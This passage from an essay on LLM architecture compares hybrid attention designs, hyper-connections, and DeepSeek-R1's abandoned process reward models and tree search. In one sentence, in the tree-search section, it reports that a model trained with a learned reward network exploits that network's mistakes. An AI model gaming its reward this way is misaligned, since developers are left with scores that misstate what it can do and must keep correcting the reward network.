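The Qwen team provided better evidence on that point when it kept the three-to-one layout in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next after serving Qwen3.5 to users. However, it replaced the remaining full attention with a sparse version late in pretraining. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar change to another developer's three-to-one hybrid.

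Some of Sun's engineering complaints still apply. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning with Qwen3.5, describes a training crash in the code for the linear layers and little benefit from speculative decoding. But the model stores only about a quarter as much per token as one with full attention throughout. The account describes three linear layers to each full-attention layer as a tested optimum, because equal numbers waste memory and seven-to-one loses recall. It adds that three teams reached this ratio independently, though teams that read one another's papers aren't very independent.

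Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, made the strongest claim for hybrids in the same month as Sun's post. Its report, *Kimi Linear*, refines Gated DeltaNet to give finer control over what the memory forgets. Moonshot claims that a hybrid using this layer is the first to outperform full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. The company then built the layer into Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi (2026). Moonshot reported that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* notes that the company credited this gain not only to the new attention but also to a change in how layers connect, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training recipes.

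### Whether the reports conflict

In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these accounts. They trained a full-attention transformer and six hybrids, each alternating full attention with one layer type that uses less compute. Three hybrids used sliding windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and the others used Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. For each design they fitted two scaling laws, one for ordinary loss and one for a measure of how well the model predicts long documents.

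The curves for ordinary loss nearly coincided. Early in training, the designs differed widely on long documents, and the one with the 2,048-token window did worst, but they approached a similar level as training continued. To find out why, Qiao and colleagues limited how much text different layers of the trained models could reach. Limiting the full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens made long-document prediction much worse in every hybrid, while limiting the layers that use less compute hardly mattered. All of these designs relied mainly on the full-attention layers for long-range prediction, which would explain why they ended up performing similarly.

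The window size in the sliding-window layers affected how soon the full-attention layers learned to use distant text. A window of 2,048 tokens already contains most of what helps to predict the next token, so looking further back improves predictions only slightly. With a 128-token window, full attention can improve predictions more, and the heads that retrieve distant information develop earlier. A larger window can therefore be worse for long texts when training is short, even though it seems safer because it removes less context.

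On this account, a short comparison of hybrids mostly measures how fast they learn. That could explain some of the disagreement among developers, but it doesn't fit MiniMax's sliding-window result well, because MiniMax continued training for up to trillions of tokens and still saw a large gap. The two results concern different procedures, though, since MiniMax's models had started with full attention everywhere, whereas Qiao and colleagues trained every hybrid from scratch. Qiao and colleagues also worked at a much smaller scale. Their largest model had 0.66 billion parameters, was trained on about 100 billion tokens, and took inputs of at most 32,000 tokens. MiniMax's hybrid still scored 99 at that length.

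In their own results, the 128-token hybrid scored 35.3 on a set of long-text tests at about 0.2 billion parameters, while full attention scored 25.1. At about 0.7 billion, full attention led by 47.2 to 46.1. The second gap could be noise, but the hybrid's ten-point lead had disappeared.

They also recommend removing the position encoding from a hybrid's full-attention layers, which raised the score from 46.1 to 52.9 at the larger size. Qwen tried the same change in its own hybrid and saw no harm in pretraining. However, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that after post-training, the model was much more likely to keep generating text without stopping. Qwen kept the encoding because of this problem, which even an accurate scaling law for pretraining loss could not have predicted.

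Most of the apparent conflict among developers comes from differences in the designs they tested. MiniMax rejected a linear layer whose memory fades at a fixed rate and a conversion to sliding windows. Qwen and Moonshot adopted linear layers that correct their memory, and trained with them from early on. A conflict remains because *The MiniMax-M2 Series* concludes that no efficient variant reliably matched full attention in production, while Moonshot claims to have beaten it. MiniMax gives no results for Gated DeltaNet or Moonshot's version of it, so each company may be right about what it tested.

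### A bet on the transformer

Two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public bet on whether a transformer-like model will still hold the state of the art on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Frankle is betting that it will, Rush is betting against it, and the bet is still open.

The result could depend on how one counts hybrids. A model like M3 should count as transformer-like under almost any definition, since it still uses ordinary attention, but over less of the text. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 are harder to classify. Three-quarters of Qwen3.5's layers are recurrent. *What Broke & Why* calls the linear layers the model's backbone, because removing them multiplies its perplexity by more than 35,000, compared with about 82 for removing the attention layers. But a trained network depends on whatever layers it trained with,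 so this doesn't show which layers a designer could have left out. Qiao and colleagues found that long-range retrieval happened almost entirely in full attention, and no developer discussed here has dropped attention completely.

The phrase "transformer-like" favours Frankle. A design that alternates token-mixing layers with feed-forward layers, and still needs attention in every fourth one, looks more like a modified transformer than a replacement. Rush would clearly win if a purely recurrent model topped the rankings. The bet could be hard to judge if the company behind the leading model doesn't publish its architecture.

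### Hyper-connections

Large runs have tested other kinds of structure too. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to its input, x + F(x), so whatever entered the first layer can pass unchanged to the last. Researchers call this path the residual stream. Hyper-connections widen it into several parallel streams. If X holds all the streams, a layer computes

X_new = R·X + w·F(r·X)

where r sets how much the layer reads from each stream, w how much it writes back to each, and the matrix R mixes the streams with one another. Training sets all three. The extra streams give the network more room to carry information between layers without making the layers themselves larger.

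DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported in its 2025 paper on manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) that larger models with unconstrained hyper-connections became unstable in training. The instability comes from R, because a 60-layer network multiplies the original signal by 60 of these matrices in turn. Suppose there are two streams, and each R keeps 0.9 of a stream's own value and adds 0.3 of the other's. If both streams start at 1, they grow to a harmless 1.2 after one layer, but to 1.2^60, or about 56,000, after 60. If the mixing weights added up to slightly less than 1, the signal would shrink toward zero instead.

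DeepSeek's repair requires the entries of R to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. In the example, 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.75 and 0.25. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so no value can exceed the largest one before it, and the total across the streams stays the same. The product of two such matrices has the same form, so these guarantees hold at any depth. To get a matrix into this form, DeepSeek repeatedly divides its rows and then its columns by their sums.

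Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a simpler design with four streams and no mixing matrix, in which a gate controls how strongly each layer reads each part of the streams. To check stability without a full-size run, the team trained moderate-sized models at four times the best learning rate, which causes problems that otherwise appear only at large scale. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that the loss spiked frequently with the previous structure but not with the new one. Because the optimiser had also changed, the team compared two models that differed only in the gate and found that the gate was a key contributor to the stability.

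Someone could have predicted the instability from the equations, as with the growing features in the LLoCa jet tagger. Adding a restriction allowed the structure to scale, which conflicts with a simple reading of the bitter lesson but not with Sutton's actual argument, because the restriction concerns how signals pass through a deep network and builds in no knowledge of language. Stress tests have limits, though. When Qwen let each block use only its two most active streams, the change barely raised pretraining loss at first but did increasing harm as training went on.

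### Tree search and step-by-step rewards

DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, received rewards mostly for correct final answers. The DeepSeek-R1 paper briefly describes two methods with more structure that didn't work.

DeepSeek gives three reasons for abandoning its process reward model, a second network that scores each step of the reasoning. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels weren't good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, when a network assigns the rewards, the model being trained learns to exploit that network's mistakes, so the developers have to keep retraining the reward network. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement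 learning.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It had the model break its answers into parts and explored alternatives using a value model that estimated how promising each partial answer was. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess position, which has a few dozen legal moves, so DeepSeek limited how far each branch could expand. The search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. AlphaGo improved because its value model got better as it played, but DeepSeek couldn't train a value model for text that was accurate enough to start this cycle.

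Sutton's rule favours both search and learning. DeepSeek failed to combine them, but others have succeeded on tasks with two things DeepSeek lacked: well-defined steps and at least a partial check that a model can't pass with merely plausible text. In the same month as DeepSeek's paper, Microsoft researchers reported with rStar-Math that tree search and a step-scoring model greatly improved small models at mathematics. Their models wrote each step partly as computer code, which the system could run to discard faulty steps. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, whose full description appeared later in 2025, searches for proofs in a formal language in which software checks every step. DeepSeek's failure is therefore better evidence about open-ended text than about tree search in general, and DeepSeek doesn't claim that the methods can't work.

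### What developers choose to publish

DeepSeek's passage is unusual in reporting failures at all. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a public record of architecture experiments, criticizes developers for rarely documenting which ideas they abandoned and why. MiniMax's sliding-window experiments became public partly by mistake. Sun explains that the company had left the code for them in M2's public release, and he described the failed attempt because people asked why the final model didn't use that code.

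A developer's report on a new model is also an advertisement for it. MiniMax explained the drawbacks of efficient attention when it was selling a full-attention model, and the drawbacks of full attention when it was selling a sparse one. Both explanations may be accurate, but the company would not have published them if it had chosen differently. A developer's design choices are harder to fake than its claims, because a bad choice of structure can waste an entire training run. Even so, a company may adopt a slightly worse design because it is much cheaper to serve, so adoption doesn't show that the design preserved quality.

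The most impressive results tend to be the hardest to attribute to a single structure. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beats the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on eight of fourteen tests with about a ninth of the training compute. But Qwen changed the attention, the residual stream and the optimiser between the two models, and added large lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. The controlled comparisons in such reports are much more informative about a single structure, but they are smaller and usually use one run per design.

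Unreported failures are the most serious omission for someone judging how reliable small tests are, because outsiders can't count the structures that did well in small runs but that developers scaled up and then dropped without reporting it.
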